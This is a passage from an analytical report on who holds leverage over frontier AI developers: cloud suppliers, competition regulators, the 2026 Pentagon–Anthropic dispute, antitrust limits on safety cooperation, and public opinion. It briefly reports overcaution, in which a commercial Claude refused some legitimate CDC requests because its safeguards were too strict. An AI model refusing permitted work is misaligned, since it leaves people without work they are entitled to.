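| SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI | 63% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Alphabet, the parent of Google | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
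| Amazon | 1.5% |

These figures suggest that Anthropic has more leverage over SpaceX than over Amazon, but they don't account for how easily each side could replace the other. While chips are scarce, SpaceX could probably find another tenant within months, but Anthropic would struggle to replace that much capacity in 90 days. In a glut, Anthropic would have the stronger bargaining position.

Anthropic acknowledges much of this in the risks it lists for investors. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its bills are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, notes that Anthropic's success depends on access to computing power, and that competition and infrastructure costs could hobble it. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, which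 would eventually reduce its dependence on cloud providers. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* thought Anthropic's range of suppliers gave it more room for error than a smaller developer has, but warned that contracted capacity doesn't necessarily have power and permits.

### Is a supplier without a vote powerless?

Anthropic's largest suppliers hold shares without general votes. Their agreements also cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each investor can waive its own cap. Amazon owns 14.6%, so it has presumably waived its cap, or the cap counts shares differently. These terms alone don't show that the investors lack control over Anthropic.

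OpenAI's history is strong evidence against that conclusion. Microsoft never controlled OpenAI's board, yet until April 2026 Microsoft's contract kept OpenAI from selling its main API products through Amazon. A company's access to customers is as important as most of the matters its directors vote on.

Price also gives suppliers influence, because a supplier with spare chips can charge a great deal for them during a shortage. When Anthropic ran short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, it spent roughly $5 billion on short-term computing, nearly 30% of its revenue.

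Suppliers also set the interest rate on the credit they give developers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement that lets Anthropic pay rent on equipment from the chip company Broadcom with up to $42 billion in promissory notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a breach period, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. A billion dollars of rent deferred for three years would grow to about $1.31 billion at the lower rate and $1.47 billion at the higher one.

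Google and Amazon have tied some of their investment to Anthropic's growth. Google could defer part of its promised funding if Anthropic missed revenue targets, and Amazon's April agreement offered up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic reached milestones for computing capacity. If Anthropic held back a model for six months of safety testing, Google couldn't vote against the delay, but Anthropic might miss a revenue target, which would let Google defer a payment. It is unclear how much pressure this creates, because the targets are blacked out in the published contracts and Anthropic says it has historically exceeded them.

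Priority for scarce chips may matter more to a developer than price. A supplier that also trains models has to decide whose order to fill first, and a developer could lose its lead if a delivery came three months late. Anthropic's right to leave after a serious breach would be of little help, because leaving wouldn't get it any chips. There is no well-known case of Google or Amazon delaying Anthropic's capacity to help its own models. But data centres run late so often that an outsider would find it hard to tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary one.

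Cloud marketplaces bring in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue, which gives the companies that own them leverage over Anthropic. A cloud company could bundle its own model with other services at a discount or recommend it ahead of Claude. It would lose some fees on Claude sales, so it would have to expect to earn more from selling its own model.

Apple has leverage over AI developers through distribution alone, without shares or computing contracts. It put ChatGPT in front of iPhone users in 2024, but in January 2026 it chose Google's Gemini as the basis for the next generation of its own models, a decision in which OpenAI had no say.

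All these threats are less credible if the supplier would share the damage. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, while Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year. Amazon therefore has far more to lose as a shareholder than as a supplier, and it would be foolish to ruin Anthropic over those payments. A smaller threat, such as giving another customer priority over Anthropic for new chips, would be much more credible.

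The claim is right about formal authority, since no published term lets Amazon or Google order a developer to release a model. But the developer's board has to consider their prices, funding and sales channels when it decides how long to test one.

Non-voting shares also make this influence harder to see. Anthropic's filing has sections on principal shareholders and related-party dealings, but the rules for those sections are based on voting securities. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the largest relationships in the filing therefore fall outside both sections.

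### What competition authorities found

Merger law applies only if one company gains enough control or influence over another. Regulators have had to decide whether partnerships between platforms and AI developers meet that test, and their conclusions have varied by partnership.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It believed that in 2019 Microsoft had gained "material influence" over OpenAI's policy, the lowest level of control that British merger law recognises, but it did not find that this had later increased to de facto control. It took into account that OpenAI had recently become less reliant on Microsoft for computing power, and it warned that the decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

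The CMA also closed its inquiries into Anthropic's partners. In September 2024 it dropped the Amazon case because Anthropic's British business was too small to meet the legal thresholds, so the outcome is not evidence of how much influence Amazon had. In November it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

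Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the contracts behind Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had obtained, to varying degrees, shares of the developers' revenue, rights to be consulted, and some control or exclusivity rights. The developers had also agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds.

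The FTC's staff saw three possible harms. The partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled people, raise the partnered developers' costs of switching clouds, and give the cloud companies technical and business information that nobody else had. This access to information is easy to overlook on a stakeholder map. A company that rents out the chips for a large training run may learn roughly when a competitor's next model is coming. The report did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

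These findings fit the distinction between authority and leverage fairly well. The CMA accepted that a company can materially influence another without controlling it, and the FTC's staff found influence in contracts that left the cloud companies well short of a majority. But the evidence is old for this industry. The CMA's 2024 finding that Google had no material influence over Anthropic is weak evidence about 2026, because Google has since pledged Anthropic up to $40 billion more and Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion in return.

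## Governments as regulators and customers

Cloud companies influence AI developers through voluntary contracts. Governments sign contracts too, but they can also fine a developer, take its model off the market or stop other firms from dealing with it, all without its consent. In 2026, Anthropic had a dispute with the US Department of Defense, a customer that had both kinds of power.

### Proxy or party

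A stakeholder map can treat a regulator as a proxy for the public, acting for people who can't test a model themselves, or as a party with interests of its own. Officials have a reason to be cautious, because approving a model that causes a disaster may end their career, while nobody is likely to blame them if a useful model arrives six months late. But an official who hopes to work for a developer, or whose minister wants a national champion, has reasons to be lenient. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often get the regulation they want.

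The choice greatly affects the earlier worked example, in which a developer considers delaying a model by three months. Suppose a regulator could block the release.

| Party | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Cloud partner | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Public, if the regulator is its faithful proxy | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 80 |
| Public, if the regulator is a separate party | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
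| Regulator, as a separate party | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 32 |

The public ranks first on both measures if the regulator is treated as its proxy, because the regulator's power then counts as the public's own, but its product is the lowest of the four if the regulator is treated as a separate party.

It is safer to give the public and the regulator separate rows in a stakeholder map, with an arrow from the public to the regulator and a note of the evidence that the regulator does what the public wants. Combining them in one row means assuming that they agree, which is often what the mapmaker needs to find out. The attorneys general who set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring have a legal duty to protect charitable assets, but they are also elected politicians who have to campaign for office.

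### Which government

"The government" is too broad an entry in a stakeholder map for most decisions, because ministries and regulators want different things and courts can overrule them. A defence ministry wants capable models with few restrictions on their use. A consumer regulator wants fewer people harmed, and a finance ministry may mostly want the tax revenue.

American states and the federal government also disagree about how to regulate AI. California and New York have passed their own AI safety laws, while the White House has pressed for a single, lighter national policy. The European Union has been divided too. In late 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation of the most general models, partly because they hoped to have successful developers of their own.

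As with employees, it helps to treat parts of a government as separate stakeholders when they would act differently on the decision at hand. When the decision is whether Anthropic may sell to the US government, this means separating the Pentagon from the intelligence agencies, and sometimes one Pentagon official from another.

### What regulators can demand

The table lists the main rules that apply to frontier developers in Europe and the United States.

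| Rules | Enforcer | Start | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, on general-purpose models | European Commission | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
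| Federal agreements | None | September 2026 | None |

The EU's powers are the strongest. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of annual revenue (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so its largest possible fine would be around $2 billion. The Commission has yet to show how it will use these powers, though it reportedly plans to open investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December.

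SB 53 relies more on public disclosure than on coercion. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also bans retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report one internally.

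SB 53 has three weaknesses. First, developers write their own frameworks, so a company that promises little is harder to catch breaking its word. Second, the new whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A salesperson who discovered such a risk would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Third, the $1 million fine is small, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The law will probably influence developers mainly by giving journalists, investors and plaintiffs' lawyers something to quote.

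New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The version legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these limits down to $1 million and $3 million in the final law.

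Federal oversight relies mostly on promises, such as the voluntary safety agreement that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026. A developer that broke the agreement would not be fined, but the administration might react in other ways, and its reaction to Anthropic earlier that year was severe.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each demanded

The best account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin sets out the facts that neither side contested. (The order calls the department the Department of War, the name the Trump administration prefers.)

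American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and on weapons that operate without human control. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control such weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it preferred.

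The Pentagon held that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier shouldn't add limits of its own. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials could phone the company in real time to ask for an exception. If so, a commander would have good reason to object. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in approving operations.

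At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

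These threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to the armed forces and the other that it was essential to them. On February 26, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### What the government did

On February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped an aircraft maker from using Claude to answer customers' emails and Amazon from supplying Anthropic with chips.

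Michael finished a four-page memo afterwards, on March 2, and Hegseth signed a formal determination the next day. He used two laws meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems. According to Lawfare, the only publicly reported earlier use of these powers was a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, and that order covered only intelligence contracts.

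On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael may have been trying to settle the dispute while Hegseth was trying to win it, or both may have seen the designation as a way to get better terms. Either explanation is hard to reconcile with the memo, in which Michael had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

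Other agencies obeyed Trump's order within hours or days. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Claude, and the Treasury stopped using it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise Claude. But in April, after Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos.

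### How the other parties reacted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a staff memo leaked to The Information, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, the Pentagon was using models from OpenAI and SpaceXAI on classified systems by September. Anthropic's rivals gained business from the dispute, and their readiness to supply the Pentagon weakened Anthropic's position.

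Some of the rivals' staff opposed the government's actions. Thirty-eight people working at major AI companies told the court that these actions would discourage experts from debating the technology's risks. Unlike the signers of earlier staff letters on military use, they were not asking their own employers to give up a contract.

Investors and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Trade associations including TechNet (2026) filed a brief in the case Anthropic brought in Washington. In the California case, associations of government contractors described cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and feared that the same could happen to their members. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but a stakeholder map should record that interest, because even a defence contractor that had never heard of Amodei's red lines now had a stake in them.

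### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Lin suspended all the government's measures before her on March 26 and struck down most of them on August 27: Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic, the orders agencies had issued to carry out Trump's, and one of the two designations. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

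The challenge to the other designation went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) denied Anthropic's request to suspend the designation, describing the harm as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On September 25, the court upheld the designation two to one.

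To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government had harmed it, and that the speech had caused the harm. The two courts reached different results, but they disagreed only about the third point. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the key passage of the Washington ruling, in which Judge Gregory Katsas accepts the first two.

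Katsas relied on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still hired it. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same timeline. The restrictions had been in Anthropic's terms for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk, and the punishment came the day after Amodei publicly criticised the government's demand. In his memo, Michael also counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" against it.

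Anthropic's final refusal and its public statement were the same document, so the timing doesn't show whether the government punished it for refusing the contract term or for speaking publicly. The breadth of the punishment is better evidence. The refusal explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why the housing finance regulator should stop or why an aircraft maker shouldn't use Claude for its emails. Lin is more convincing about those broader measures, which the Washington court wasn't reviewing. The case is closer for the narrower decision to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. If another developer quietly refuses the same term and the Pentagon just buys elsewhere, then Anthropic's speech probably made the difference.

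The courts also disagreed about the danger. The government first said that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but by March 24 it was arguing instead that the company might tamper with future versions. Lin later found that Anthropic couldn't switch Claude off, since it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Katsas worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), which could happen without sabotage. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude had refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, apparently because its safeguards were too strict for the agency's work. But the version built for defence agencies had looser safeguards, and the two disputed limits existed only in the contract, so removing them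 would not have made the model more reliable.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington because she thought the law didn't authorise the designation at all. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had sharply criticised Hegseth at the hearing in May.

### Where the dispute stands

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. According to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026), 17 former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The court had apparently not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cites three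 major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, though the split vote makes a rehearing more plausible.

For now, the Washington designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and with contractors' civilian operations. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* notes that the government's lawyers had already told Lin that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, a retreat from what Hegseth had announced.

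Neither court has said the Pentagon must buy from Anthropic, and a final victory for Anthropic might not bring the Pentagon back as a customer. Michael said in September that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

### When a customer can also punish

As a customer alone, the Pentagon had little leverage over Anthropic. Its agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, and Anthropic took in that much every 13 hours in the third quarter of 2026. The company was smaller in February, but it could still have done without the contract, and it had offered to leave.

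The Pentagon could cost Anthropic far more through coercion than by ending their agreement. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, at least twenty times the agreement's yearly value. Almost all of that loss would have come from other organisations. In Frooman's terms, the government was withholding resources through allies, but these allies had no choice, whereas an ordinary customer would have to persuade others to join a boycott.

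The Pentagon also depended on Anthropic. Michael admitted that relying on one company's model had been a mistake. The department gave itself 180 days from early March to remove Claude and had still not finished in the second week of September, although Lin's injunction may have slowed it down. This dependence gave Anthropic some leverage in February, but most of it was gone by autumn. Michael said troops preferred the newer version of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, though he had reason to present the replacements favorably.

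The coercion didn't make Anthropic drop the two restrictions, and the company's stock market listing went ahead in November. But that is weak evidence that Anthropic could have survived the full measures, because the courts had blocked most of them since March. The Pentagon got the models it had asked for, without a supplier's limits, from Anthropic's competitors, and it probably would have got them without punishing anyone. Any further effect of the punishment came from warning other companies. That effect is hard to observe because there are no court records when a developer quietly drops a restriction before negotiating.

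The dispute also complicates treating government as the public's proxy. Hegseth said that the president and the American people alone should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". That argument is strong for military operations, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. It is much weaker for domestic surveillance, because the government might watch the same people it claims to speak for. Anthropic also claimed to protect those people, though nobody had elected it to do so. A map of this decision should therefore list the public separately from both the government and Anthropic.

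### Safety talks between competitors

Governments can also affect safety by making developers afraid to cooperate. Employees across the industry have asked for a way for developers to slow down together. But American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay products would be an obvious target for enforcement.

Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that letting engineers compete on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court might likewise reject a developer's argument that it agreed with competitors to wait because the models were dangerous.

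Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The Associated Press reported both positions in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They may both be right, about different kinds of work. Two companies that share a method for detecting deception in their models take little legal risk, because neither gives up any sales, so waiting for a waiver would be an excuse. Agreeing to hold their models back until June would carry a great deal of legal risk, and it would be reckless to do that without a waiver.

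On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Subscribers plausibly have a stake, since a real agreement to slow down could leave them paying for worse models. But they have to prove that an agreement existed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that it isn't enough for competitors to behave alike if each could have had its own reasons. Companies can also legally join in asking the government for laws that would restrict competition. Statements such as "we would slow down if everyone did" look more like a request or an opinion than a deal.

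The subscribers' case would be much stronger if they found messages in which two companies agreed on release dates. Even if the subscribers lose, the lawsuit may discourage cooperation, because executives who speak in favour of a slowdown must now expect lawyers to read their speeches. Plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses.

A promise from the Justice Department not to prosecute wouldn't solve this, because private plaintiffs could still sue. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help with shared testing methods, but developers would need protection from private lawsuits too before agreeing to a joint delay, and that usually requires an act of Congress.

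The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, is already such an act. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether an agreement to slow the release of AI models would qualify, and developers might hesitate to involve the government under a law it could also use to compel them.

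## The public: a large stake and few direct powers

The public would suffer most of the harm if an AI model caused a disaster, but it has less direct power over developers than governments, which can fine them or order them to withdraw a model. Most people can only cancel a subscription, vote or complain. To have influence, they need to act together in large numbers or rely on officials, judges, campaigners and journalists to act for them.

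### Users, workers, authors, neighbours and bystanders

"The public" is too broad for a single row on a stakeholder map. People who use AI models mostly want them to be capable, cheap and available soon. But a truck driver who expects self-driving trucks may want the technology to arrive as late as possible. Novelists and illustrators whose work went into training data want payment or the right to refuse, and either would raise developers' costs and probably users' prices. Neighbours of a planned data centre worry about noise, water and electricity bills. If they block it, the developer will usually look for another site, where residents may face the same problems. People who could die in an accident involving a model, possibly everyone, would benefit from months of testing, which would delay the model's release to users.

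Many people belong to several of these groups. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of American adults who had never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, which means 62% had used it. In February 2026, 63% told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly. These figures suggest that roughly a quarter of adults, at minimum, have used AI and also think it is advancing too quickly, though they come from separate surveys. An accountant, for example, can save an hour a day with a chatbot and still fear how later models will affect accountants' jobs.

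### What Americans tell pollsters

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. Of these, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% said the pace was "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

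About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

These answers are a better guide to what people worry about than to what they would give up. Respondents could call every goal important, and nobody asked whether they would accept a three-month delay with a worse model in the meantime. "Too fast" also covers quite different fears. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job, which a safety test wouldn't prevent.

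Other polls with different wording found similar majorities saying "too quickly". The February survey, in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. The "too quickly" share was almost the same as AP-NORC's, but only 19% said "about right" and 2% "too slowly". The majority who want a slower pace therefore looks solid, but some of the "about right" answers in the AP-NORC poll may have come from people with no firm opinion. In a poll of registered voters described in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, six in ten also said "too quickly", though the question was about the use of AI rather than its development.

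The polls differ more on the gap between the parties. AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI was developing too quickly. YouGov (2026) had found a gap of only five points around the start of June, 71% to 66%. Some Republicans may have followed President Trump, who publicly opposed a slowdown, but two polls by different firms can't establish that.

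Age doesn't separate AI's supporters from its opponents very well. In the YouGov poll, 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, against 18% of older people. But in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, Generation Z was the most pessimistic. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also describes younger adults as deeply sceptical.

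All these pollsters interviewed only Americans, so their samples exclude people abroad, who could also die in an engineered epidemic. The samples also contain too few novelists and people living near data centres to report either group's views separately.

### Why large groups do so little

Developers feel less pressure than one might expect when nearly two thirds of a country wants AI to slow down. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups often fail to pursue a common interest. Suppose a campaign costing *C* would get a company to change a decision, and *n* people would share a gain of *V* equally, whether or not they had helped. The group should pay for the campaign whenever *V* is greater than *C*, but a single member would do so only if *V*/*n* is greater than *C*.

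Suppose a cluster of data centres would add $60 a year to the electricity bills of a million households. Together they would lose $60 million a year, so a $500,000 campaign that stopped the project would save them far more than it cost. But no household would spend $500,000 to save $60 a year. They could split the cost at 50 cents each, but each household would do better to let the others pay, because its own contribution would not change the result. A company that expected to make $20 million a year from the project would willingly spend $500,000 to defend it, even though its gain would be only a third of the households' loss.

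Olson thought large groups overcome this mainly through compulsion, as with taxes, or by offering members something non-members can't get, such as a trade union's legal help. Neither ChatGPT's users nor the people a misused model might kill have such an organisation, and the potential victims also don't know that they would be the ones killed.

### How neighbours stop data centres

Local opponents of data centres have been much more effective. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of these projects were only delayed, and a project can stall for several reasons, so the figure probably overstates the effect of local opposition.

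In October 2025, Microsoft dropped a data centre planned for Caledonia, Wisconsin, and cited the community's objections. In August 2025, all seven members of Tucson's city council voted against Project Blue, a large complex that local reporters linked to Amazon. The objectors changed the project but didn't stop it, and its developer carried on outside the city limits with a cooling system that needed far less water.

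Olson's theory explains part of this success. A few hundred households beside a site may each expect to lose thousands of dollars in property value, so they are a small group with concentrated losses, much like a company with concentrated gains. They already know one another, and the decision belongs to a local council whose members could lose their seats over a few hundred votes. If the council refuses to rezone the land, the opponents don't need to persuade the developer.

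The theory is worse at explaining why people who live miles away turn up. They would gain little by winning and could leave the work to others. Some presumably come because they are angry or enjoy doing something with their neighbours, and spending an evening at a public meeting takes little effort.

Even a small cost to households reduces support for local data centres. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. But objecting in a poll takes almost no effort, so anyone who wants these people to organise still faces Olson's collective action problem.

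Companies have responded mostly by addressing electricity prices. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay enough for electricity that its data centres wouldn't raise residents' bills, and Anthropic made a similar promise the next month. These promises help people who live near the data centres, but not people worried about the models trained there. Local campaigns would help the second group only if they made computing power scarce enough to slow the whole industry, and Data Center Watch's count is far below what that would take.

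### Who acts for the public

People who can't organise need someone to act for them. The table gives one example of what each kind of proxy has changed.

| Proxy | Who chose it | Whom it answers to | Something it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected officials | Voters | Voters, though donors have influence too | AI safety laws in California and New York |
| Courts | Politicians or voters, depending on the court | Higher courts | $1.5 billion for authors, in a settlement with Anthropic |
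| Campaign groups | Their founders | Their boards and donors, sometimes members | Co-sponsored California's SB 53 |
| Journalists | Editors | Owners and readers | OpenAI's exit agreements |
| Companies' consultations | The company | The company | One principle in Claude's instructions |

Elected officials have the best claim to speak for the public, but people vote on many issues at once. Neither party is widely trusted on AI either. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. AI executives' political donations also give candidates a reason to listen to the industry.

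In October 2026 Mark Levine, New York City's elected comptroller, urged Anthropic to pause its stock market listing until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Levine also oversees public pension funds, which could have declined to buy the shares. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) relays a report that the company contacted him within days. Anthropic still went public five weeks later. One group of pension funds has little leverage over an offering that many other investors want to buy into.

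In a November letter, officials in five Democratic-led states pressed Anthropic to explain how its warnings of catastrophe fitted with its plans to go public. The Chinese news agency 财联社 (2026), in *Anthropic上市前遭质疑*, notes that the Democrats had just won both houses of Congress and the governorships of Texas, Georgia, New Mexico and Nevada, all important data-centre markets. Those victories are hard to attribute to AI, but the new governors will have more leverage over developers than a letter gives them.

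Journalists can act within days. Kelsey Piper's reports in Vox in May 2024 led OpenAI to drop the terms that had kept former employees quiet. But readers can't dismiss a reporter, and publishers have their own interests in AI. Less than two weeks after Piper's first report, Vox's owner announced a deal licensing its articles to OpenAI. The deal doesn't seem to have softened the coverage, but a stakeholder map should still record it.

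AI companies have also consulted the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a set of principles and trained an experimental model on them. The model performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's own principles and showed less social bias in tests. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. OpenAI has run similar projects. In 2025, it surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries, and it then revised some of its rules for model behavior.

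One principle is a modest but real result. The larger limitation is that Anthropic asked people how a chatbot should behave, not whether to build a more powerful one or how long to test it first. It was also free to ignore the answers. A consultation would give the public some leverage if the company promised beforehand to follow the result or publish its reasons for refusing.

### Musk v. Altman

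Courts can compel a developer to act, but only if someone with a legal claim sues. Authors were well placed to sue because copyright belongs to identifiable people. A judge held in June 2025 that Anthropic could legally train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. In September the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. A class action like this one solves Olson's collective action problem fairly well, because the lawyers take a share of the total and therefore have a reason to pursue claims too small for any one author to bring.

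It is much harder to sue over a mission. OpenAI's charity exists to benefit humanity, but humanity can't go to court. California law lets only a few parties sue over the misuse of charitable assets:

- the charity itself
- its officers and directors
- people with a property or contractual interest in the assets, or a right to get them back
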